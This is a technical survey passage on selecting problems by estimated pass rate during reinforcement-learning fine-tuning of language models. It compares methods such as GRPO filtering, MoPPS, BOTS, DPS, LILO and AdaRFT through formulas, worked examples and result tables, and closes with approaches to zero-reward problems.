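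The HA-DW paper also checked the bias directly. It took 50 problems from each of two datasets, all of which Qwen3-4B-Base had solved exactly once in eight attempts, and measured the model's pass rate on each over 128 attempts. The rate was below one in eight for 24 of the 50 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and for 15 of the 50 from DAPO-Math-17k. So most of these problems were no harder than the eight attempts had suggested.

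This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives the average p-hat for a known p. A trainer must instead estimate p from p-hat, and that estimate depends on how common hard and easy problems are in the pool. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 were equally common, problems with one success in eight attempts would have an average pass rate of 0.2, well above the observed 0.125.

### Pooling past attempts

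A trainer that returns to the same problems can reduce noise without extra rollouts by reusing old results. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, do this because estimates from 8 or 16 rollouts fluctuate from one pass through the data to the next, even if the model stays the same. DRIFT stores one number per problem and updates it whenever the model attempts that problem:

new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × latest p-hat

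This is an exponential moving average. An attempt's influence shrinks by a factor of α with every later visit.

Pooling reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel, but it also mixes in results from weaker, earlier versions of the model. Both effects are easy to calculate. After many visits, the moving average has √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times the noise of a single group, and the average age of its evidence is α/(1 − α) visits. Suppose a problem's pass rate is near 0.5 and rises by 0.05 between visits, with eight rollouts each time:

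| α | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (latest group only) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Using results from earlier visits to a problem helps here, but giving them too much weight is worse than ignoring them. The best α depends on how fast the model is learning, which varies between problems and over the training run. With a large dataset, the model may see each problem only once per pass, so results from four visits ago are four passes old.

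DRIFT uses the moving average to sort problems into easy, medium and hard, and gives successes on medium problems the strongest reinforcement. It derives the cutoffs from the chance of a silent group. For example, if the trainer accepts a 50% chance with groups of eight, problems with an average below about 0.08 count as hard. Sorting the problems this way saves no rollouts, because DRIFT weights them after the model has attempted them. Luo and colleagues report a mean score of 79.5% on science and tool-use benchmarks, 9.5 points above GRPO, but DRIFT also adds self-distillation, a store of past successes and token-level weights, so the moving average may account for little of the gain.

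Staleness is most extreme when an estimate is never updated. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) calls the mismatch "Difficulty Shift" and reduces it by re-ranking only the next batch of problems before the model trains on it. Li and colleagues measured the mismatch in a curriculum that sorted all problems from easy to hard before training. At step 5,500, the next 500 problems had an average pass rate of 0.40 in the original estimates and 0.56 with the current model. The curriculum still finished slightly ahead of ordinary GRPO, with a best test accuracy of 65.2% against 64.4%. It used only the order of the problems, which goes out of date more slowly than the pass rates themselves.

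Another way to save rollouts is to stop early on unpromising problems. *SPEED-RL* (2025) first generates four to eight rollouts per problem and completes the group only for problems that qualify. The estimates are always fresh, but a short screen misses most hard problems. At p = 0.05, four rollouts all fail 81% of the time. The screen also reintroduces the bias of mixed groups. If a problem with p = 0.05 passes a four-rollout screen with a mixed result and then gets twelve more rollouts, the average p-hat over all 16 is 0.10, twice the true rate.

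### Predicting the pass rate before any rollout

Past results can also predict which problems are worth attempting. Methods that make this prediction are mainly compared with DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of rollouts that all pass or all fail, but has to generate rollouts for a problem before rejecting it.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, introduced a predictor called MoPPS. It stores two numbers for each problem, a for successes and b for failures, which both start at 1. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability, whose average is a/(a + b). After a group with s successes, the update is

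a ← λa + (1 − λ) + s

b ← λb + (1 − λ) + (G − s)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old evidence survives. For the primes problem, two successes in eight give a = 3 and b = 7. The estimate is 0.3 instead of 0.25, because the starting counts pull it toward one half. If five of eight rollouts pass at the next visit and λ is 0.5, both counts become 7 and the estimate is 0.5. With no forgetting (λ = 1), it would be 8/18 = 0.44.

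MoPPS chooses a batch by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from each candidate's Beta distribution and takes the problems whose values are closest to a target, usually 0.5. Problems with few attempts have wide distributions, so some get picked by chance, and the new attempts improve their estimates.

Qu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimate. It shows how noise and drift in the pass rate add up, but as a guarantee it is empty. If e is the previous error, δ the largest change in the pass rate per step and η an allowance for sampling noise, the new error is below

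λ(e + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

When applied repeatedly, this bound converges to 1/2 + (λδ + η)/(1 − λ). Always guessing a pass rate of 0.5 would give an error of at most 1/2.

The experiments are better evidence. In mathematics, arithmetic puzzles and geometry, the rank correlation between predicted and measured pass rates rose during training and settled above 0.5. The correlation probably understates how good the predictions were, because the measured rates are noisy. When Qu and colleagues estimated the pass rates with the untrained model and never updated them, the correlation fell over the run and accuracy fell in the later stages.

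MoPPS updates a problem's counts only when the model attempts it. A problem rated too hard with high confidence can therefore keep that rating long after the model has improved. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) makes this criticism of all predictors that treat each problem separately.

*BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moves every problem's counts a little toward their starting values at each step, so that old estimates become less certain even when no new results arrive. It also infers results for problems the model did not attempt. It stores each problem's pass rates for a weak and a strong reference model, and works out where the current model falls between the two. Suppose that on the latest batch the weak model averages 0.3, the strong one 0.7 and the current one 0.4. The current model is then a quarter of the way from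 the weak model to the strong one, so for a problem with reference pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8, BOTS predicts 0.35.

By default BOTS forgets 10% of its counts per step and gives inferred results a tenth of the weight of real ones. With groups of 16, the evidence for a problem attempted at every step levels off at the equivalent of 160 rollouts, and for a problem never attempted at 16. Shen and colleagues varied the rate of forgetting on a 1.5-billion-parameter model training on mathematics:

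- With no forgetting, BOTS increasingly chose problems the model had already mastered, and training never reached the best score of random selection.
- With complete forgetting at every step, selection was close to random, and training again fell short of that score.
- With 10%, training reached the score in 72% of the steps.

Since each step uses the same number of rollouts, the last result means 28% fewer rollouts, and selection took under 0.2% of training time. In other tests, a 7-billion-parameter model needed half as many steps on logic puzzles but 6% more on code. Measuring the reference pass rates also takes rollouts, unless the dataset already includes them. BOTS did better overall than a version meant to represent MoPPS, but MoPPS's published update can discount older results and that version never does.

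### Predicting whether a group will be mixed

GRPO can learn from any mixed group, so a trainer may not need the pass rate itself. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) predicts only whether a problem's next group will be all wrong, mixed or all right. For each problem, the method (DPS) stores the probabilities of these three states and a three-by-three table of how often the problem has moved from one state to another. When the model attempts the problem, DPS records the resulting state and updates the table. At every step, it also uses the table to project the probabilities forward. For example, if a problem moves from all wrong to mixed one time in five and was last seen all wrong, it has a 20% chance of being mixed at the next step. DPS then picks the problems most likely to be mixed.

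This model, known as a hidden Markov model, treats each group's result as the problem's true state. This is a simplification, since a problem with p = 0.05 switches between all wrong and mixed by luck alone. It may do little harm, because such luck is part of what DPS has to predict. In many tasks, about 90% of the problems DPS chose gave mixed groups, but their pass rates were not necessarily near one half. With eight rollouts, a group is mixed 94% of the time at p = 0.3 and 99% at p = 0.5, so DPS can hardly tell these problems apart.

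Mao and colleagues also saw a risk that problems with poor estimates would be chosen less and less often, so their estimates would never improve. DPS gradually reduces the weight of old entries in its tables, which moves the estimates for neglected problems back toward an even spread of probabilities. In one test, predictions for the 256 least-attempted problems were only slightly less accurate than for randomly chosen ones. Many of those problems were probably very easy or very hard, and therefore easy to predict. As with BOTS, predictions were worse with either no forgetting or complete forgetting.

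MoPPS and DPS come from largely the same team, which tested both on MATH against the same baselines. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Rollouts, 1.5B model | Accuracy | Rollouts, 7B model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 737,000 | 48.6% | 287,000 | 59.3% |
| Dynamic sampling | 2,933,000 | 52.0% | 1,147,000 | 62.4% |
| MoPPS | 737,000 | 51.8% | 287,000 | 62.2% |
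| DPS | 737,000 | 52.1% | 287,000 | 63.1% |

Both predictors matched dynamic sampling with a quarter of the rollouts, and the differences in accuracy are too small to rank the three methods. The saving in time was smaller. The 1.5-billion-parameter run took 32 hours with DPS, 89 with dynamic sampling and 27 with random selection. Mao and colleagues attribute the five extra hours DPS took over random selection to longer answers, since prediction takes almost no time.

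### Learning to judge difficulty from the text

All of these predictions rest on little information about a problem until the model has tried it, unless someone supplies reference pass rates. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, instead train a value model, the kind of second network that GRPO dropped, to estimate the current model's chance of success on a problem. The trainer then selects problems with predictions near 50%, which they found to be the most sample-efficient. Because the value model uses the same parameters for every problem, experience with one problem can improve the estimate for another, including one the model has never attempted. Selection needs no rollouts and takes little compute, because the value model only has to read a problem, while a rollout can run to thousands of tokens.

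Sharing evidence in this way reduces stale estimates for neglected problems, but it can introduce correlated errors. When each problem has its own count, the errors in the estimates are mostly independent and tend to cancel across a batch. If a network is wrong about one type of problem, its estimates for all problems of that type will be off in the same direction, and the trainer may then avoid the attempts that would correct them.

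## Does choosing problems by pass rate improve training?

Choosing problems by pass rate usually reduces the number of updates a model needs, and several studies also report final accuracy one to four points higher than with random selection. But the trainer also generates rollouts for problems it then rejects, and counting these can eliminate much of the saving in compute. In some experiments, selection made no difference.

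### How the selection works

The simplest design applies a difficulty filter once, using pass rates measured before training. It can also sort the remaining problems from easy to hard. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 (January 2025), an early example of a sorted curriculum, assigned problems fixed difficulty levels and gradually introduced harder ones. It also sampled problems in proportion to 1 − p-hat, so a problem with one success in eight attempts came up seven times as often as a problem with seven successes.

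Other designs filter at every step, using the current model. DAPO's dynamic sampling is the loosest of these, since it only requires a mixed group. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrower band and refill the batch as follows:

1. Sort the problems by how often the model has attempted them, with the least attempted first.
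2. Start groups of G rollouts on many problems in parallel, up to a fixed limit.
3. When a group finishes, compute p-hat. If it lies in the band, add the group to the batch. If not, discard the group.
4. Keep starting new problems until the batch is full, then cancel the unfinished groups and update the model.

Without the refill, batches would shrink and vary in size, which can destabilize training. The cancellations favor problems with short answers, because their groups finish sooner. But a cancelled group does not count as an attempt, so the problem returns near the front of the queue.

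LILO selects the candidates with the highest learnability rather than those within a fixed pass-rate band, so it always fills its batch, even when the best candidates have low learnability.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, avoid discarding rollouts altogether. Their method, AdaRFT, gives every problem a fixed difficulty rating from 0 to 100 and keeps a target rating T. At each step the model trains on the 1,024 problems with ratings closest to T, and the trainer then adjusts the target:

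new T = T + 50 × tanh(2 × (average reward − 0.5))

The tanh function is nearly a straight line close to zero and flattens out further away, which prevents very large jumps in the target T. T rises by 10 points if the model passes 60% of its attempts and by 33 if it passes 90%. T doesn't change when the model passes half.

AdaRFT uses the current model's pass rate only as an average over the whole batch. With 1,024 attempts, the standard error of that average is about 0.016, so the noise in single-problem estimates hardly matters. Each problem's difficulty rating is the percentage of 128 attempts that a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failed.

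### The argument for the middle

Most of these methods aim for pass rates near one half, and two mathematical results support that choice. Foster and colleagues bound what a single update can achieve. For a small step, the gain in average reward is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by σ, then

squared length of the gradient ≤ (average squared length of a rollout's score) × p(1 − p)

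This is an upper limit, so it rules out fast progress on problems with a pass rate near 0 or 1 but doesn't guarantee any progress on problems near one half. The factor p(1 − p) drops out of the bound when the trainer divides by σ, as GRPO does.

Bae and colleagues instead derive a lower limit, on a different quantity. They assume that training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.) The ideal model under this objective multiplies the starting probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The divergence between the starting model and this ideal one is exactly

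D = log(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues approximate this for large β and obtain

D ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

The right-hand side is largest at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. They conclude that problems of medium difficulty offer the most to learn.

The inequality does not hold as stated. Its proof assumes that 1/β is small and drops the terms of order 1/β³, which are negative for easy problems. With p = 1/2 and β = 1, D is 0.120, below the claimed lower bound of 0.125. For every p from 1/2 up to 1, D is below the claimed bound whatever the value of β. The formula is a good approximation when β is large, but trainers usually set β far below 1. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses 0 or 0.0001.

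For small β, the exact formula favors hard problems. At β = 0.1, D is 6.7 for a problem with p = 0.1, 4.3 for one with p = 0.5 and 0.9 for one with p = 0.9. But this doesn't make hard problems the best choice, because D measures how far the model is from the ideal one and doesn't measure how fast training can close that distance. Training will close it slowly on a problem the model almost never solves. The case for intermediate pass rates therefore rests mostly on the size of the gradient and on experiments.

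### Testing the width of the band

Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, after first fine-tuning it on 1,107 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Each of the 256 GRPO steps used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Problems used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model before GRPO) | 20.2% |
| All problems | 26.3% |
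| Current p-hat between 0 and 1 (mixed groups) | 27.3% |
| Current p-hat between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4% |
| Current p-hat between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8% |
| Current p-hat between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% |
| Current p-hat between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Only hard or only easy problems removed (six versions) | 23.8% to 25.9% |
| Filtered once by the initial model, 0.2 to 0.8 | 26.3% |
| Filtered once by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.2 to 0.8 | 28.4% |

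Every symmetric band beat plain GRPO, by up to 3.8 points, and every one-sided band did worse than it. The one-sided results are puzzling because, if groups that are all right or all wrong contribute nothing, removing some of them should do no harm. Yet removing only the all-wrong groups lowered accuracy to 24.9%, while removing both kinds raised it to 27.3%.

Noise is one likely reason, because AIME has 30 questions and each one moves the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The largest AIME improvement that Bae and colleagues report, 10 points, is the difference between one correct answer and four.

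The reward design may also explain part of the benefit of filtering. On top of the point for a correct answer, the reward gave up to one point for formatting and one for keeping to English, so groups that were all right or all wrong could still produce a gradient. When rollouts in such a group differ slightly in format, GRPO divides the small reward differences by an equally small standard deviation, which can make the updates as large as those from differences in correctness. Filtering out these groups removes those updates.

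Filtering once by the initial model's pass rates gave no improvement over using all problems. Filtering to the same pass-rate range at every step, using the current model's pass rates, gave 29.8%. Sorting the filtered problems by difficulty made little difference, giving 26.7% with the initial model's ratings and 27.8% with the external model's.

A further measurement by Bae and colleagues suggests why another model's pass rates worked better than the model's own. They saved the batches that the online filter had chosen with the band from 0.2 to 0.8, then tested several fixed models on them. The model in training failed about half of its attempts throughout the run. The checkpoints from before and after GRPO both failed more often on the later batches than on the earlier ones, so the selected problems were becoming harder. The external model failed less often than the initial checkpoint but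 more often than the final one. It therefore resembled the trained model partway through the run, and a band based on its pass rates probably stayed useful for longer.

For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 37.3% after fine-tuning, 39.6% with plain GRPO, 39.9% with mixed groups only and 41.8% with pass rates limited to between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper's headline gains of 12 points on AMC, another American competition, and 4.5 points on average are relative to the fine-tuned model. The gains over plain GRPO are 4.8 and 2.2 points.

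A narrow band also takes more sampling. With 16 rollouts, the band from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts only groups with seven, eight or nine successes, so it rejects a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 about 45% of the time. If all pass rates were equally common in the pool, the trainer would sample an average of 5.7 groups for each one it used, compared with 2.4 for the band from 0.3 to 0.7. In the experiment, the narrowest band exceeded plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the steps, but filling its batches made the whole run longer.

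### Counting the discarded rollouts

LILO's threefold saving is a saving in training steps. Foster and colleagues count how many steps LILO needs to reach the best test accuracy of the same algorithm without it. In their PPO and GRPO runs, the model attempts four problems for every one it trains on, so each step uses four times as many rollouts. The last column below adjusts for this:

| Algorithm and training data | Final accuracy without and with LILO | Reduction in steps | Rollouts used, relative to the baseline |
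|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1%, 21.8% | 2.5 times | 1.6 times as many |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1%, 53.2% | 1.9 times | 2.1 times as many |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5%, 37.1% | 1.5 times | 2.7 times as many |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8%, 24.9% | 3.2 times | about a third |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2%, 55.9% | 3.3 times | about a third |

VinePPO is a version of PPO that samples many continuations of each attempt to judge its intermediate steps. It already uses about 500 samples per problem, so LILO's extra attempts add little to the total. With PPO and GRPO, LILO reached the baseline's accuracy in fewer training steps but needed more attempts.

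Foster and colleagues reply that sampling takes little time compared with training. A PPO step in their setup took 20 seconds of sampling and 200 seconds of training. LILO raised the sampling time to 80 seconds, so training with 2.5 times fewer steps still roughly halves the total time. They also note that LILO often leveled off at a higher accuracy, which the baseline might never have matched even with extra rollouts.

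The first reply depends heavily on the model. The LILO experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and sampling takes a much larger share of the computation for models that reason at length. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, used two to five times as many workers for rollouts as for updates. If computation splits in the same proportion as workers, quadrupling the number of rollouts would triple the computation per step even at the lowest of those ratios. Since LILO reduced the number of steps by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5 in the PPO and GRPO runs, it would then need more computation than the baseline to reach the same accuracy.

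DAPO's dynamic sampling has the same problem. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, it beat random selection by about three points but used four times as many rollouts. Faro and colleagues gave each method 256,000 rollouts on a task about dice probabilities, and dynamic sampling reached 25.4% accuracy while random selection reached 31.9%. The size of the gap is uncertain because dynamic sampling's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across random seeds. Still, dynamic sampling made fewer updates because some of its rollouts went to groups it discarded. Predicting pass rates in advance avoids most of these wasted rollouts.

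### The pool, the model and the baseline

Shi and colleagues tested AdaRFT on three pools of 10,000 competition problems, made up mostly of hard problems, mostly of easy ones, or of an even mix. They compared it with plain PPO and with PPO on a pool filtered once. That filter dropped problems that the model had solved in at most 10% or at least 90% of 40 attempts. The scores are averages over six benchmarks after 100 steps:

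| Model | Pool | PPO | PPO, filtered once | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mostly hard | 37.4% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Even mix | 37.2% | 37.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mostly easy | 38.5% | 38.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly hard | 44.2% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Even mix | 44.7% | 44.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly easy | 45.1% | 45.0% | 45.9% |

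A single round of filtering lowered accuracy slightly in four of the six cases, which agrees with what Bae and colleagues found for filtering by the initial model's pass rate. Filtering only once removes many problems that would have become useful later in training.

AdaRFT gained more than two points on the mostly hard and evenly mixed pools, and less than one on the mostly easy pools. These results suggest that it helps when many problems are too hard at the start. Its target begins at zero, so the model gets the easiest problems first, but on an easy pool random selection already supplies plenty of them. Shi and colleagues write that AdaRFT helps most when the pool is unbalanced, but it gained about as much on the even mix as on the mostly hard pool.

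These gains also depend on a few test questions. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the even mix, the 40 questions of AMC 2023 accounted for 2.1 points of the 2.2-point gain. Without those questions, AdaRFT would have scored below plain PPO when the smaller model trained on the mostly easy pool.

Rating the problems' difficulty also takes a lot of compute. Rating 10,000 problems with 128 attempts each takes 1.28 million rollouts, while 100 training steps with one attempt per problem take about 100,000. The extra compute is easier to justify if many training runs share the ratings, and Shi and colleagues have published theirs. They also found that 64 attempts per problem would usually give nearly the same rating.

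They tried three target rewards and found that 0.5 gave better accuracy than 0.2 or 0.8. Their account of the other two runs is hard to reconcile with their algorithm. A target of 0.2 should make the update rule raise the difficulty until the model fails 80% of its attempts, but they report that this run produced easy problems and high rewards.

Gains were generally smaller for the larger models. In Bae and colleagues' study, the best pass-rate band added 3.8 points over plain GRPO at 3 billion parameters and 2.2 at 7 billion, and AdaRFT's gain on the even mix shrank similarly. This is weak evidence of a trend, because each study compares only two model sizes and a few test questions could account for the differences.

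The model's earlier training may matter more than its size. Foster and colleagues took Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and continued training it on the same dataset with LILO. LILO still found batches of problems with high learnability, but accuracy barely improved. They suggest that the model may have reached its capacity, started to overfit, or forgotten old problems as it learned new ones. They also mention that Havrilla and others had tried two older curriculum methods on language models and seen no improvement over PPO.

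Selection also does little to reduce overfitting. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between them. By then, high-learnability problems were so scarce that Foster and colleagues had to double the candidate pool. They also tried storing high-learnability problems and refreshing the store only occasionally, which works for simulated robots but led to severe overfitting in language models.

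### Moving beyond medium difficulty

Li and colleagues tested whether a model should keep training on problems of medium difficulty. In one set of runs, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only on GSM8K problems that it currently solved in three to five of eight attempts. In another, the model moved through five overlapping bands, from problems it solved five to seven times out of eight to problems it solved one to three times. Every 50 updates, they tested the model on 128 held-out problems from the current band. When its score had not clearly improved for 100 updates, they moved to the next band, starting from the best checkpoint.

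Averaged over three seeds, test accuracy was 64.4% for ordinary GRPO and 64.5% for the fixed medium band. The staged curriculum reached 65.9% in its fourth band, which contained problems with two to four successes, but its accuracy fell to 64.1% after 100 updates in the hardest band. The rise and the fall both appeared in all three seeds.

The comparison is, if anything, unfavorable to the staged curriculum, because Li and colleagues report the other methods' best test accuracy at any point in the run but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test set. The decline in the hardest band is harder to interpret, because extra training in the fourth band might also have lowered accuracy. But in the one run they describe in detail, training on the hardest band lowered accuracy on that band's held-out problems from 52% to 45%.

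Li and colleagues found no gain from the medium band, which conflicts with the results of Bae and colleagues. The refill step probably explains part of the difference. Bae and colleagues replaced each rejected group, which put more useful groups into every update. Li and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, so rejecting a problem meant skipping an update. The problem pools also differed. The model in Li and colleagues' study already succeeded on about two thirds of its attempts before training, so random selection gave it many mixed groups anyway.

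Faro and colleagues argue that any fixed pool eventually runs out of useful problems. They use programs that generate problems from a few settings, such as the number of dice and the number of faces on each, and call each combination of settings a level. Their method stores levels and gives each problem a priority of 1 − p-hat if at least one rollout succeeds, and zero otherwise. With eight rollouts, this priority is highest at one success, while p-hat(1 − p-hat) is the same for one success as for seven. The method chooses levels with a high average priority more often, and it often changes one setting to create a new level. It also replaces about 30% of its choices with random levels.

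They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the dice task for 500 steps, with four seeds per method:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform choice from fixed levels | 31.9% |
| Three methods that prioritize existing levels | 31.2% to 33.3% |
| Prioritized levels plus random new ones | 33.5% |
| Uniform choice plus small changes to levels | 47.1% |
| Prioritized levels plus small changes to them | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

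Choosing among existing levels made almost no difference, and adding random new levels helped only slightly more. Prioritizing levels by pass rate became valuable once the trainer could build new levels from the ones it chose. The full method trained for 27.8 hours, compared with 18.7 for the fastest baseline, but it had already reached 68.0% after 18.7 hours, so longer training does not explain the result.

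The dice task probably exaggerates the weakness of fixed pools, because the trainer started with only eight levels, while a dataset such as ORZ57K has 57,000 varied questions. The full method's advantage was also smaller in shorter runs. After 200 steps on an arithmetic puzzle, it scored 50.9% and the best baseline scored 44.7%. On a task of finding the largest island in a grid, prioritizing fixed levels scored 52.0% and uniform choice scored 45.3%, but the spread between seeds was nearly as large as the gap.

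### Selection in a recent reasoning model

ZAYA1-8B, a reasoning model from Zyphra, combines several of these methods. Washbourne and colleagues report no separate tests of its training stages, so it is unclear how much any form of selection contributed to its strong final scores.

Its reinforcement learning began with 84,604 already filtered mathematics problems and puzzles. All had earlier pass rates of at most 0.75, and most had far lower ones. In every stage with checkable answers, the trainer also used dynamic sampling, with 16 rollouts per problem.

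The next stage used 400 programs that generate problems at adjustable difficulty. Before it began, Washbourne and colleagues found the difficulty in each program at which the previous stage's model would pass half of its attempts. They fitted S-shaped curves like those of item response theory to the results, so they did not have to test every difficulty. During training, the difficulty rose by one when a group's pass rate exceeded 0.7 and fell by one when all 16 rollouts failed.

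This rule usually leaves the difficulty unchanged across a wide range of pass rates. A group raises the difficulty only 4% of the time when the true pass rate is 0.5, and lowers it only 3% of the time when the rate is 0.2. Washbourne and colleagues therefore start each program at a pass rate near 0.5 but let the rate drift well away from there, whereas Bae and colleagues use narrow bands.

They also weight the selected problems by pass rate. For tasks with checkable answers, they divide each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In the notation used earlier, the update becomes

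(1 − p-hat) × (S₊ − S₋)

A group with one success in 16 gets a multiplier of 0.94, and a group with 15 successes gets 0.06.

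## How does training change the pass rates that steer it?

Even with a fixed set of problems and a verifier that makes no mistakes, the feedback between pass rates and updates can correct some failures and prolong others. A problem loses weight as the model masters it and regains weight if the model starts to fail it again. But a problem the model almost never solves produces almost no updates, so its pass rate tends to stay near zero.

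### How fast a pass rate grows

Both effects appear in the one-parameter model, where θ sets a problem's pass rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In very large groups, GRPO raises θ in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), and Dr. GRPO raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). Multiplying by p(1 − p), the slope of the curve, gives the growth of p per step:

GRPO: η × (p(1 − p))^1.5

Dr. GRPO: η × (p(1 − p))^2

where η is the learning rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the GRPO formula for a perfect verifier, writing it in terms of the failure rate, 1 − p.

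The pass rate p grows fastest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.05, it grows about 12 times slower under GRPO and 28 times slower under Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the slowdown under GRPO increases to about 21 times, because small groups weaken its update most at extreme pass rates. The slowdown under Dr. GRPO remains 28 times, because small groups shrink its average update by the same factor at every pass rate. At still lower pass rates, nearly every mixed group of eight has exactly one success, which fixes GRPO's multiplier at 0.33. Growth then falls with the square of p under both methods.

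Rad and colleagues also solved the GRPO equation exactly. The quantity (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)) rises by η/2 per step, so subtracting its values at two pass rates gives the time between them. Dr. GRPO's equation has a similar solution. The table shows how long a problem takes to reach a pass rate of 0.5, relative to a problem that starts at 0.25 under the same method:

| Starting pass rate | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
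|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 27 | 208 |

These figures assume very large groups, so GRPO's delays are longer in practice. Under GRPO, a problem that starts at a pass rate of 0.001 stays below 0.05 for 87% of the time it takes to reach 0.5.

### Head starts and stranded problems

Above a pass rate of 0.5, the feedback is stabilizing. If the pass rate of a mastered problem slips from 0.99 to 0.80, GRPO's large-group multiplier rises from 0.10 to 0.40, and training pushes the rate back up. Progress also slows as the problem nears mastery. When the number of steps t is large, the failure rate under GRPO is close to 4/(ηt)², so the total number of steps must double to cut the failure rate to a quarter.

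Below 0.5, a problem's pass rate grows faster as it rises, so a small head start becomes a large one. If one problem starts at 0.05 and another at 0.01, the second has only reached about 0.03 when the first reaches 0.5.

A pass rate of exactly 0 never changes in this model. Language models rarely give a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, but over a finite run a very small probability can have the same effect. At p = 0.001, a group of eight attempts includes a success less than 1% of the time. Over ten passes through the data, with one group of eight per pass, there is a 92% chance that the model never succeeds. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes an extreme case in which the task was far beyond the model and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

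### Transfer between problems

The growth model gives each problem its own parameter, so training on one problem can't help or harm another. A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, and this is the most important thing the growth model leaves out.

Transfer from simpler problems can raise the pass rate of a problem the model almost never solves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the pass rate is 0.3^5, or 0.0024. If training on simpler problems raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the pass rate becomes 0.168. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both correct and incorrect answers rises from 2% to 77%, though the model has never solved the problem during training.

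Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, show that smooth progress from easy to hard problems depends on how closely the difficulty levels are spaced. They analyze a small transformer that learns to chain steps together, where longer chains are harder. If the chains at each level are only a modest multiple of the length of those at the level before, the shorter problems still produce updates while the longer ones become learnable, so training progresses from one to the other without an explicit curriculum. If the levels are far apart, progress stops for a long time and then resumes abruptly. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. With large gaps between the lengths, the harder problems gave no training signal for long periods, and some never improved. The theory covers only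 part of learning, because its transformer already performs each step perfectly and has to learn only how to combine them.

Transfer can also be harmful. Nguyen, La and Nguyen (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that learning to solve some problems lowered the model's chance of solving others. Problems that the original model was already likely to solve improved the most, while problems with low initial pass rates got worse. To counter this, they concentrate training on the problems with low pass rates. The losses may not be permanent. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that updates can begin to raise the probability of unlikely correct answers once the likely ones have converged, and shows this in a toy model with a handful of possible actions. For a problem left with a very low pass rate, recovery could still take longer than any real training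 run.

### What to do about zero reward

Zero-reward problems can make up much of a dataset. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17k, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems.

More elaborate training methods do not necessarily help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at first. Dr. GRPO left it at zero, as expected, but so did three methods that seemed better suited to the task:

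- With VinePPO, every sampled continuation failed, so every intermediate step looked equally bad.
- A second method scored steps with the help of another model that could sometimes finish the task. This produced a signal, but the trained model began to repeat characters and words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models were too different.
- A third method rewarded the model for getting at least one success in several attempts. On hard problems, its large penalties for failure made training unstable.

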